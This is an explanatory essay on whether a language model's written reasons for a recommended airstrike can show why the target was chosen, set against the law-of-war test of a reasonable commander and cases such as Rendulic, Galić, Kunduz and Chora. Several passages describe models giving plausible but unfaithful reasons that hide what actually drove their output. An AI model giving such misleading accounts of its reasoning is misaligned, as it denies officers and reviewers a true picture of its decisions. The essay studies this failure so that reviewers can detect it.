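# AI Reasoning Traces and the Legal Test of a Reasonable Attack Decision

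## What does it mean for an AI system to state its reasons for an attack?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what a military force may attack and how. It judges an attack by what the attacker knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, before the attack began, so the outcome alone does not determine whether the attack was lawful. Armed forces now use software to find and rank targets, and some of that software contains language models, which can write out reasons for their recommendations. After a strike that kills civilians, a court, a military investigator or a UN inquiry will want to see those reasons. How much they prove depends on what kind of text they are and how they were produced.

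In an invented case, an air force is fighting in a city, and a system built around a language model recommends bombing a three-storey building. Before the recommendation, the model writes a one-page reasoning trace that contains four reasons. An enemy headquarters has transmitted by radio from the block. Two vehicles belonging to that headquarters parked outside on three nights. An informant named the street. Drone footage from the past two days shows no civilians going in or out. An officer reads the page and approves the strike, and the bomb kills eleven people sheltering in the basement. Months later, a reviewer, meaning anyone who judges the decision afterwards, has the page.

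The page makes four factual claims, and the reviewer can check each one against the radio intercepts, the footage and the informant's report. If records show that the officer opened the page, it is also evidence of what the officer had read. But it does not establish that the four claims are the reasons the system picked the building. The page could look exactly the same if the model had also been given an old target list with the building's address on it, and would have recommended the building on that basis whatever the footage showed.

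### The three duties and the path to approval

The rules on attacks are mainly in Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in parallel customary law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes. Three duties matter here.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. If it is unclear whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

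Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, using all the information reasonably available.

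All three duties concern what can be expected at the time of the decision, so a reviewer asks whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have decided the same way. Three of the four reasons in the invented case concern distinction. Only the drone footage bears on expected civilian harm, and none of the reasons concerns the choice of bomb or the hour of the strike. A reviewer can see this gap without knowing how language models work. It is only a reason to investigate further, since someone on the staff may have estimated the civilian harm separately.

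The 2021 NATO doctrine divides this kind of staff work into several stages. National forces and subordinate commands submit possible targets to a candidate list, and a Target Validation Board decides which are valid. The commander normally chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Specialists then match validated targets to weapons and look for unwanted effects, and the commander approves a prioritized list that serves as a formal order to engage. Subordinate commands plan and fly the missions, and staff assess the results. The doctrine states that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. A quicker procedure, dynamic targeting, handles targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and staff must complete any remaining development and validation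 in that time.

The people involved in a strike decision may see different amounts of a model's written reasons. An analyst who nominates a building may read the model's full page, the validation board may see two lines of it in a target folder, and the officer who approves the strike may see only an entry on a list. Before a reviewer can assess how the reasons affected the decision, someone has to establish who read them.

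### Systems that recommend and systems that fire

The system in the invented case is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

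The line between supporting an attack decision and making it can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, also caution that the word "support" assumes a benefit to the human decision-maker, when some uses appear to diminish that person's role. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It insists that humans must make the legal determinations, including whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, and that responsibility for them cannot pass to a machine. On that view, the model's reasons are information for a person to consider when making those determinations.

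Most decision-support software does not give reasons for its output. Older systems follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can inspect the formula. Image classifiers instead learn from pictures that people have labelled, and score a new picture by how closely it matches what they learned. According to the ICRC, such a system might identify a missile by its resemblance to the objects marked "missile" in its training data. The output is a label and perhaps a number, such as 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, with no argument to support it.

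A language model's output does look like a reason. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that language models have been used in Iran to identify and prioritize targets. A language model can also be chained to a classifier. In the invented case, the language model might have written the sentence about the two vehicles from nothing but a classifier's score, and the officer would still read it as a reason.

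### How a language model comes to write reasons

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model generates everything it writes this way, including both recommendations and reasons.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model asked how many apples John has left after giving two of his five to Jane. The model writes down the starting number, then the subtraction, then the result, instead of just printing "3". Recent "reasoning models" routinely produce such text, often at great length. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, calls the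 units of this text reasoning tokens.

One good reason to take the trace seriously is that it can affect the model's answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the trace is part of the input by the time the model reaches its answer. Tests in a military setting partly support this. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 136 military decision scenarios, tested five models with explicit reasoning and found modest but consistent gains in decision quality and legal compliance. Based on a reading of the traces, it judges that models made to write out their steps were much more likely to raise legal considerations before deciding.

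That is evidence that writing reasons affects decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the stated reasons produced a given decision. To produce each token, the network carries out an enormous number of arithmetic operations that never appear in words. These operations draw on the whole input, including parts left out of the trace. In the invented case, the old target list is still in the input while the model writes about radios and parked vehicles, and it may have influenced the decision from the first line. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a paper on mental health support for soldiers, describes reasoning models as offering "transparent rationales" for accountable decision support. A rationale in plain English can be readable without being transparent in the sense of showing what caused the output.

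### Four things called "the AI's reasoning"

When officials or engineers speak of "the AI's reasoning", they may mean the trace, an explanation shown to the user, an explanation computed by a separate tool, or a log. A reviewer who asks for one of these may well receive another.

Users of commercial models often cannot see the trace, which is the raw text just described. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the "thinking" text they receive is always a summary, and that the full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise describes reasoning tokens that users see only in summarized form and that the system discards after each turn of a conversation. The company's openly published gpt-oss models do provide the raw text, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought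 in gpt-oss*. An armed force that runs an open model on its own computers could therefore keep every trace, but one that rents a model on ordinary commercial terms might have only summaries.

The user may therefore see a shortened version of the trace. They may also see a post-hoc explanation, which is a new account that the model writes after its answer because the software or the officer asked for one. The model writes it with the same next-token loop, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model has no access to the internal process that generated the output it is explaining. The page in the invented case could be a trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation, and the three might look identical in print.

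Separate tools produce another kind of post-hoc explanation. One well-known tool, LIME, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each part of the input mattered. In the invented case, such a tool might assign a high score to the old target list and a score near zero to the informant. The result is a set of approximate weights rather than a story. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such methods are hard to apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters because they require so much computation.

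A log records a system's inputs, outputs and actions, and when they occurred, but not its reasons. It can show which files the model retrieved, which version was running and what time the officer pressed "approve". McCanna, a software developer, complained in a 2026 blog post that a user of Anthropic's coding agent can log this kind of information but cannot recover the reasoning behind the agent's actions. A reviewer may still find the log more useful than the trace, because it would show that the old target list was among the inputs, which the trace left out, although it could not show how much the list mattered.

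### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

Researchers distinguish between the plausibility of stated reasons, which is how well they convince a human reader, and their faithfulness, which is how well they match the factors that actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two strictly separate because an explanation can have either without the other.

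Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model must judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is implausible (option A) or plausible (option B). The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could certainly take one. When the researchers swap the two options and change nothing else, the model picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only that one. Together, the two answers suggest that the model chose B because of its position, which neither explanation mentions.

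A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one pair of answers is weak evidence, and researchers who measure faithfulness use many pairs. The method is easy to apply to the hypothetical case. Suppose the building was second on a list of five candidates. An investigator could reorder the list, run the system again several times, and check whether it still recommends the building or switches to whichever candidate is now second and gives four new, equally sensible reasons.

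A trace can faithfully report a model's reasons even when those reasons are bad. If the model did rely on the drone footage, but the footage covered only the front door, then the trace is faithful and the recommendation is poor. Such a trace is still useful to a reviewer because it shows where the error is. A trace that gives plausible reasons the model did not use is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. They write that if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case.

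Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, the officer's care and the reviewer's experience help little with this, and a legal adviser who finds the four reasons convincing has assessed only their plausibility. Any explanation simplifies, so someone looking for a single counterexample will nearly always find one. They therefore proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than dismissing explanations as worthless. For the bombed building, that would mean testing the same model on target recommendations of the same type, since a good record on film reviews or football questions would be weak evidence.

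## When is an attack decision reasonable in law?

An attack decision is reasonable in law if a reasonably well-informed commander, using the information available at the time, could have made it. No treaty explicitly states this reasonable commander test. Judges, prosecutors and governments developed it over about sixty years, beginning with the case of a German general who devastated a Norwegian province.

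### General Rendulic and the exclusion of hindsight

In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic commanded the German army in Lapland. Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union on 3 September and told the Germans to leave within fourteen days, which was impossible. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way about 1,000 kilometres along poor roads to the Norwegian border. In mid-October the high command recalled his four best mountain divisions, about half his strength. Soviet troops could follow him by two or three land routes, and Soviet ships could land men behind his lines. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he knew little about Soviet intentions.

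Rendulic chose a scorched-earth policy. His troops removed nearly all the inhabitants of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed its housing, bridges, roads and ports. The Soviet army then did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

In February 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg gave judgment on Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages trial, which mostly concerned reprisal killings of civilians in occupied Europe. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the tribunal's reasoning on the destruction in Finnmark. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allowed an army to destroy enemy property only if the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges conceded that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show that no such necessity had existed, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they had to "judge the situation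 as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

They excluded hindsight because a commander has to act without knowing the enemy's numbers, equipment, morale or intentions. A decision made under that uncertainty can turn out to be wrong without being criminal. Lawyers now call this the Rendulic rule.

The judges considered physical evidence as well as Rendulic's word about what he had feared. They cited gun emplacements and foxholes, still visible in Finnmark years later, as signs that the Germans had expected an attack. But a German officer agreed at the trial that the order was also partly political, and called its military necessity "a debatable point".

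Later writers sometimes cite the case for more than it decided. It concerned the destruction of property, and the tribunal noted that the evacuation directly caused no loss of life. The judges held that Rendulic committed no crime by ordering the destruction, but they declined to rule on whether urgent necessity had actually existed, so they did not hold that the destruction was lawful. They convicted him on other charges and sentenced him to twenty years.

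In the same judgment, the tribunal held that a general in charge of occupied territory cannot deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters, and must ask for more if those reports are visibly incomplete. If he does not, he cannot "plead his own dereliction as a defence". That passage dealt with generals who had let their troops murder civilians, and would need some adapting before it applied to the choice of a bombing target. Still, the tribunal had already combined two ideas on which the modern test depends, that reviewers must ignore what the commander could not have known and that they may hold against him what he should have found out.

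### The treaty text and the states' declarations

Protocol I, adopted in 1977, also requires reviewers to judge an attack as of the time of the decision. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian loss "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) applies the same test to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The words "expected" and "anticipated" describe a forecast, so a low death toll does not make a strike lawful if the attacker expected it to kill hundreds of civilians for a trivial gain.

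The definition of a target also refers to time. Under article 52(2), destroying an object must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 52(3) presumes civilian use in case of doubt, and article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to call off an attack once "it becomes apparent" that the target or the expected harm rules it out.

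The treaty does not mention a reasonable commander or specify whose knowledge counts. Several states addressed the question of knowledge in declarations they made when they ratified it. Britain's 1998 declaration refers to information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Under Germany's, reviewers must judge the decision on the basis of the information available to the person responsible, "and not on the basis of hindsight". Under Austria's, the information "actually available" is decisive.

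These formulas treat hindsight the same way, but they differ on information that a commander failed to seek. A commander who never asked whether a building was a shelter could argue, on Austria's wording, that nothing more was actually available. Britain's wording leaves much less room for that argument, since information the commander could have obtained with a phone call is reasonably available. The difference may be small in practice, because Austria has also accepted the treaty duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

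The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. The rules apply to them as customary law, so exactly what the rules require is more open to argument.

### How later reviewers put the test

The phrase "reasonable military commander" came into common use through a committee's 2000 report to the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee asked who should weigh the military value of a target, such as a bridge or a barracks, against civilian lives. It observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases. It proposed relying on the judgment of a reasonable military commander, and added that in many cases such commanders would agree that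 the harm was clearly disproportionate.

The committee also held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. It then considered a case in which the system had failed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office, but they had used a flawed method to locate it from its street address and had relied on databases that did not show the embassy's current location. In the committee's opinion, the aircrew bore no responsibility, and it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. It recommended no investigation. The report is often treated as authority, but the committee was advising a prosecutor, had heard no witnesses in court, and generally assumed that NATO's press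 statements were reliable.

The best-known formulation of the test comes from the ICTY's December 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. The court convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. At paragraph 58, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making "reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test compares the commander with a hypothetical person who has the same information and must use it sensibly, whereas the Nuremberg judges had asked what Rendulic himself could honestly conclude.

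The judges applied the standard to the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. The crowd of about 200 people included soldiers and many children. The judges reasoned that the attack would have been unlawful even if Galić's forces had known about the soldiers and aimed at them, because anyone could have foreseen excessive harm to the civilians nearby.

The Israeli Supreme Court addressed the question in its 2006 judgment on the army's targeted killings of suspected militants. In a passage that *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* quotes, the court asked whether the decision was one "that a reasonable military commander was permitted to make", not what a judge would have decided. Because several answers may be proportionate in one situation, the court described a "zone of proportionality" and said its role was to guard the zone's borders, so proportionality remained a legal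 question for judges. As an example, Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, who wrote the main opinion, said that soldiers may shoot back at a sniper firing from a porch even if a neighbour might be hurt, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents. The court also required thorough verification of a target's identity before an attack and an independent investigation afterwards.

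Courts have not always kept to that division of labour. In *Prlić*, an ICTY trial chamber ruled that Bosnian Croat forces had acted disproportionately when they destroyed the Old Bridge of Mostar, even though it had found the bridge essential to the other side's front-line units. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, object that the judges counted the psychological harm to the town's Muslims, although the treaty formula covers only deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. They add that the judges hardly compared the harm with the military advantage. The appeals chamber decided the point on another ground, without ruling on proportionality.

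In *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, Nasu (2025) sees a wider pattern of outside reviewers increasingly assessing attacks in ways that commanders in the field would not recognize. He stresses that civilian deaths alone do not show that an attacker aimed at civilians or attacked indiscriminately. This follows from the treaty's wording, though a large number of deaths is a good reason to ask what the attacker expected.

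### What the test requires

A reviewer who applies the test examines four things. One is honest belief, which means the commander must really have thought that the building was a military objective and that the expected harm was acceptable. The Nuremberg judges cared about the foxholes because soldiers who dig them probably believe an attack is coming.

The test also considers the available information, which covers more than what the commander knew. It includes unread reports that had reached the headquarters, but not facts that emerged only when rescuers dug through the rubble.

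In hard cases, the related duty to seek more information often matters most. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes that no fixed list of checks satisfies article 57, because the measures required differ from strike to strike. A commander attacking from a distance usually depends on intelligence services, but must still assess how reliable their information is. The feasible measures depend on the time left, the aircraft available and the danger to anyone sent to look. Whether a commander may fulfil this duty by consulting an AI system is a separate question.

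The treaty also leaves open how sure the commander must be after checking. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn proposes filling this gap by analogy with American law on police searches, where how much evidence an officer needs depends on the kind of intrusion. States have not adopted such a scale, so two careful lawyers can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether the commander knew enough.

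Finally, the conclusion must fall within the range that a reasonable commander could reach. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, point out that reasonable commanders often weigh the same considerations differently even when the facts are clear, and that the law deliberately prefers this flexibility to a bright-line rule. A reviewer who would have called off the strike can find a breach only if she concludes that no reasonable commander could have gone ahead.

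Henderson and Reece describe the standard as objective but qualified. It is objective because sincerity is not enough, and the reviewer compares the decision with what a reasonable commander would have decided. It is qualified because that commander is assumed to have military training and experience, to be under the same pressure and to have only the information available at the time. Henderson and Reece add that the duty falls on whoever plans, decides on or carries out the attack, including a junior officer or a pilot, and that the term "reasonable commander" is often misread as identifying who owes it.

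### One strike, judged twice

The invented case of the three-storey building shows that whether an attack decision was reasonable can depend heavily on what the commander could have checked. Suppose the enemy headquarters was there, and the commander, relying on the drone footage, honestly expected the strike to kill no civilians, but it killed eleven people in the basement.

In one version, the families had reached the basement through a passage from the house next door, where no camera could see them. The city kept no register of shelters, the telephone network was down, and the air force had nobody on the ground to ask. Intercepted messages indicated that the headquarters would move before morning. The officer had no practicable way to learn about the families, and waiting would probably have meant losing the target. A reasonable commander could have approved this strike, even though eleven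 people died in it.

In a variant of this case, a relief organization had sent the air force's liaison office a list of shelters the day before, and the list included this address. The targeting staff could have searched it in a few minutes, but nobody did. The officer's belief was just as honest, the footage and the deadline were the same, and the same people died. But the list was available information, and searching it was a feasible precaution. The air force therefore failed in its duty to verify, and reasonable use of the information would not have supported the officer's expectation of no civilian deaths.

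The failure to check does not by itself make the strike disproportionate. A reasonable commander who had seen the list might have used a smaller bomb, struck a vehicle leaving the building, or concluded that destroying the headquarters justified the expected deaths. A reviewer would have to redo the proportionality assessment with the civilians included. Whatever the result, the failure to check is a breach, because the treaty makes precautions a separate duty.

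The model's page of four reasons could be word for word the same in both versions. The difference between them is a file that the page does not mention, and an investigator would have to look at what else the air force held to find it.

### Good faith and doubt in the US manual

Because the United States is not a party to Protocol I, its official position appears mainly in the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guide for its forces. Before 2023, the Pentagon stated in the manual that customary law does not oblige an attacker to presume civilian status. It expressed concern that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and weaken respect for the law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary on Articles of War, the law blog of the West Point military academy.

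The July 2023 revision reversed this. Under section 5.4.3.2, commanders must now presume that the law protects people and objects from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is the starting point for a commander's "good faith exercise of military judgment". A new section, 5.5.3, discusses feasible precautions to verify targets, with examples. When it announced the revision, the U.S. Department of Defense added that commanders in intense fighting could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they knew. Recent articles on the *Law of War Manual* page of Just Security, a US legal website, mention no later edition.

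The change drew criticism. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the new duty, however well meant, could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. The commentary on the West Point blog calls the term "presumption" a misnomer, and notes that the manual immediately includes a footnote to prevent misreading.

Another commentary on the revision in Articles of War observes that the manual still does not qualify available information with the word "reasonably", as Britain's declaration does. For a reviewer, that omission may matter more than the word "presumption". Read alone, a test of good faith and available information comes close to what the Nuremberg judges asked of Rendulic, and would favour the officer who never searched the shelter list. The manual's section on verification counts against that officer, since a list that the staff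 could search in minutes is an obvious thing to check. An American reviewer who took both sections seriously would probably reach the same result as a British one, but by relying on the duty to verify.

### A state's breach and a person's crime

One attack can be both a violation of the law of armed conflict by a state and a war crime by a person, and the two require different proof. The ICRC's casebook explains that, under the traditional structure of international law, states commit violations, and measures to stop them must be directed against the responsible state. The consequences may include an apology, compensation and changed procedures. A person who commits a war crime may go to prison. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation is a war crime. A government that fails to provide a canteen in a prisoner-of-war camp breaches the Third Geneva Convention,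 but nobody would prosecute the camp commandant for that.

A reviewer can establish that a state failed to take precautions by showing that a check was feasible and nobody made it, without deciding what anyone was thinking. To convict an individual, a court must also find a guilty state of mind, and courts have differed on which one is required.

The Galić judges required proof that the accused had attacked civilians "wilfully", which they held covers intent and recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless commander knows there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and goes ahead without caring. Where the victims' status was uncertain, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed them to be combatants. For a disproportionate attack, it had to prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that created an expectation of excessive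 casualties.

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. This is a higher threshold than Protocol I's, which includes neither "clearly" nor "overall". An attack can therefore be excessive, and so unlawful, without being a crime under the Statute. A footnote to the court's Elements of Crimes also requires, for this offence, that the accused personally judged that the harm would be excessive. Under the Statute's general rule in article 30, a person knows of a consequence only if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judges of the court have read this as excluding recklessness.

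Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact only if it negates the mental element of the crime. An officer who sincerely takes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack a school, so the mistake is a defence to that charge even if it was careless. Carelessness is not enough for guilt under the Galić standard either, but an officer who suspected that the building was a school and chose not to check could be guilty.

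In the second version of the invented strike, the failure to search the shelter list would therefore be a breach by the state. It would probably not be a crime under the Rome Statute, since the officer did not know about the families. A court applying the Galić standard would ask whether the officer had heard of the list and decided to ignore it. Courts and investigators cannot determine that from the list alone and have to establish what a commander knew by other means.

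Public findings do not always distinguish the two kinds of wrong. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported on an American strike that had destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes a passage in which the mission accuses the United States, on a standard of reasonable grounds, of the war crime of an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. The passage names no individual, which leaves open whose knowledge or intent would make the attack a crime.

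### Is a reasonable mistake a breach at all?

Calling such a strike a mistake, as governments often do, does not settle whether it was lawful. Lawfare argues that forces which fail to take the necessary measures, such as keeping their lists of protected sites up to date, may violate the law even if they never meant to hit civilians. Few lawyers would disagree, because a careless mistake breaches the duty of precautions. It is harder to judge an attacker who made every feasible check, reasonably concluded that a building was a barracks, and destroyed a school. Bo's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats targeting errors as central to the debate over these rules.

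One side reads the prohibition on attacking civilian objects literally. Article 52(1) provides that civilian objects shall not be the object of attack, with no exception for honest error. The school was a civilian object, and the state attacked it. On this reading, the commander's state of mind affects his own criminal liability but not the state's responsibility. The argument also has moral appeal. The families did nothing wrong and the state chose to bomb, so it seems fairer for the state to bear the loss its error caused than for the families to bear it.

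The other side replies that article 52(1) must be read together with the rules around it. The treaty includes rules on what attackers must do in case of doubt and how hard they must try to verify a target, and both would make little sense if certainty were always possible. Germany's declaration excludes hindsight for all the rules on protecting civilians, including article 52. If the school's true status settled the matter whatever the attacker could have known, the attack would be judged in hindsight. The general law of state responsibility does not resolve the disagreement, because whether fault is necessary depends on each particular rule.

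The second reading fits the texts better, and the Galić judges' approach to doubtful targets supports it. Compensation after an accident does not disprove this reading, because a state can pay to repair relations without conceding a breach. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States apologized, paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and agreed to pay China another $28 million for the embassy.

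Even on that reading, a state will find it harder than an individual to show that its mistake was reasonable, because it has every agency's files and so more information than any one officer can have. Some American officials knew where the Chinese embassy was, but the people who chose the coordinates did not. If a reviewer asks what the state as a whole could have learned with reasonable effort, a strike may be a breach even though each person involved acted reasonably on the information they had.

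## How do courts and military investigators find out what a commander knew and thought?

Courts and military investigators work out what a commander knew and thought from records made before and during the attack, and from what the people involved say afterwards. How much this evidence has to show depends on who bears the burden of proof. Poor records helped to acquit a Croatian general in a criminal trial, but the Dutch government lost a civil case because of them.

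### Records, interviews and the burden of proof

A planned strike leaves records. The target folder contains what the staff knew about the place, such as its location, its function and photographs of it. A collateral damage estimate forecasts civilian harm based on the chosen weapon, the surrounding buildings and the people likely to be in them. If the staff consulted a lawyer, the legal advice may show which facts the lawyer had. During the attack, aircraft record video, staff type messages in chat rooms, and radio recordings and logbooks show when each order was given. Investigators interview people later, sometimes including those who may face punishment for what they admit. If a commander orders a strike within an hour or two, there may be no target folder, only the video, the radio traffic and people's memories.

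The burden of proof determines which side loses if this evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Nasu notes that the commission that settled war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia required clear and convincing evidence because the accusations were so grave. Ordinary civil courts generally ask which account is more likely, and UN inquiries often require only reasonable grounds to believe an allegation. The same strike can therefore lead to an acquittal, an award of damages and a critical UN report even if none of the reviewers made a mistake.

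### The colonel and the fuel tankers

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base, and the fighters enlisted villagers to siphon off the fuel. The base's commander, called Colonel K. in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), had aircraft video of the tankers, several vehicles and numerous people. An informant told his staff that no civilians were there. At 1.49 a.m., on the colonel's order, American jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included two boys aged twelve and eight, sons of a villager named Abdul Hanan.

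Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation against the colonel and a sergeant who had assisted him. The relevant offence in the German war crimes code required direct intent to cause disproportionate civilian harm, so the case depended on what the colonel had believed when he gave the order. The prosecutor had 164 folders from the defence ministry, reports by German, NATO, Afghan and UN investigators, a statement the colonel wrote the day after the strike, the radio traffic with the pilots and the video. He also questioned the two suspects and two other soldiers who had been in the command centre.

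The colonel maintained that he had thought only insurgents were at the tankers. In April 2010 the prosecutor accepted this and closed the case. The colonel had ordered at least seven calls to the informant, who had proved reliable a few days earlier and whose description matched the video. It was the middle of the night, during Ramadan, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The colonel had chosen smaller bombs than the pilots recommended, and nothing in the radio traffic suggested that he expected civilian casualties.

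The death toll had almost no effect on this decision. Published counts ranged from 14 to 142 dead, and the prosecutor thought about fifty people had probably died or been injured. He held that such uncertain numbers could not show what the colonel had expected.

Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate. The court found no violation in February 2021, although it criticized the colonel's part in interviews and visits during the first two days, when the inquiry concerned his own responsibility. The judges considered that his involvement could not have spoiled the decisive evidence, because investigators had immediately secured the radio recordings and the jets' thermal images, which "could not be tampered with". Hanan had not asked the court to rule on the killing itself, so the judgment does not establish that the strike was lawful.

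The recordings showed what the command centre told the pilots and what the cameras filmed, but Taliban fighters and villagers wore similar clothes and could not be told apart on camera. For the assurance about civilians, which had come from the informant through an interpreter and a captain, the prosecutor relied on the captain's testimony that he had passed it on correctly.

The colonel falsely declared "troops in contact" that night because NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan would send aircraft only if its troops were in contact with the enemy. A record of that declaration is excellent evidence of what he told headquarters at about one in the morning, but it is poor evidence of what he believed.

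Two other reviews of much the same material were harsher. A German parliamentary commission concluded in 2011 that the colonel had partly violated NATO's rules of engagement, and that the strike was disproportionate and should not have gone ahead. It nevertheless called his decision comprehensible, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilian deaths and wrote that the presence of many civilians should have been apparent. The German civil courts sided with the prosecutor and rejected Hanan's claim for compensation, partly because they considered that the colonel could not have foreseen the civilians' presence and had taken all feasible precautions.

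### The compound at Chora

The Dutch government lost a similar dispute because it could not show why its forces had chosen the target. On 16 June 2007 a large Taliban force attacked police posts in the Chora district of southern Afghanistan and pushed back Dutch-led and Afghan troops. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District Afghanistan* says Dutch units reported fire that day from near a quala, a walled compound where families lived, and from a point about 800 metres away. Dutch-led forces bombed the compound early the next morning. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) reports three strikes within an hour and at least eleven civilian deaths, while Courthouse News puts the toll at 18.

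Four survivors of the bombing sued the Dutch state. The defence ministry argued that the compound was a military objective because the Taliban had been firing from it. The Rechtbank Den Haag (2022), the district court in The Hague, examined the state's reports, including logbooks for the hours just before the bombing, and held that they did not support the ministry's claim. The Taliban had last been active there more than twelve hours earlier and might have left since. The court found that a reasonable commander could not have treated the compound as a target at that time on so little information.

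The court's handling of the burden of proof was just as important. The survivors alleged a breach, and the court expected the state to answer with specific facts. It found that the state "has not substantiated concretely enough" that it had sufficient information when the bombs fell, according to the English translation in *Dutch bombing of quala during battle for Chora deemed unlawful* (2022), published by the survivors' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. The court therefore treated the allegation as insufficiently contested and ruled the bombing unlawful. It also rejected the state's argument that the claim was too old.

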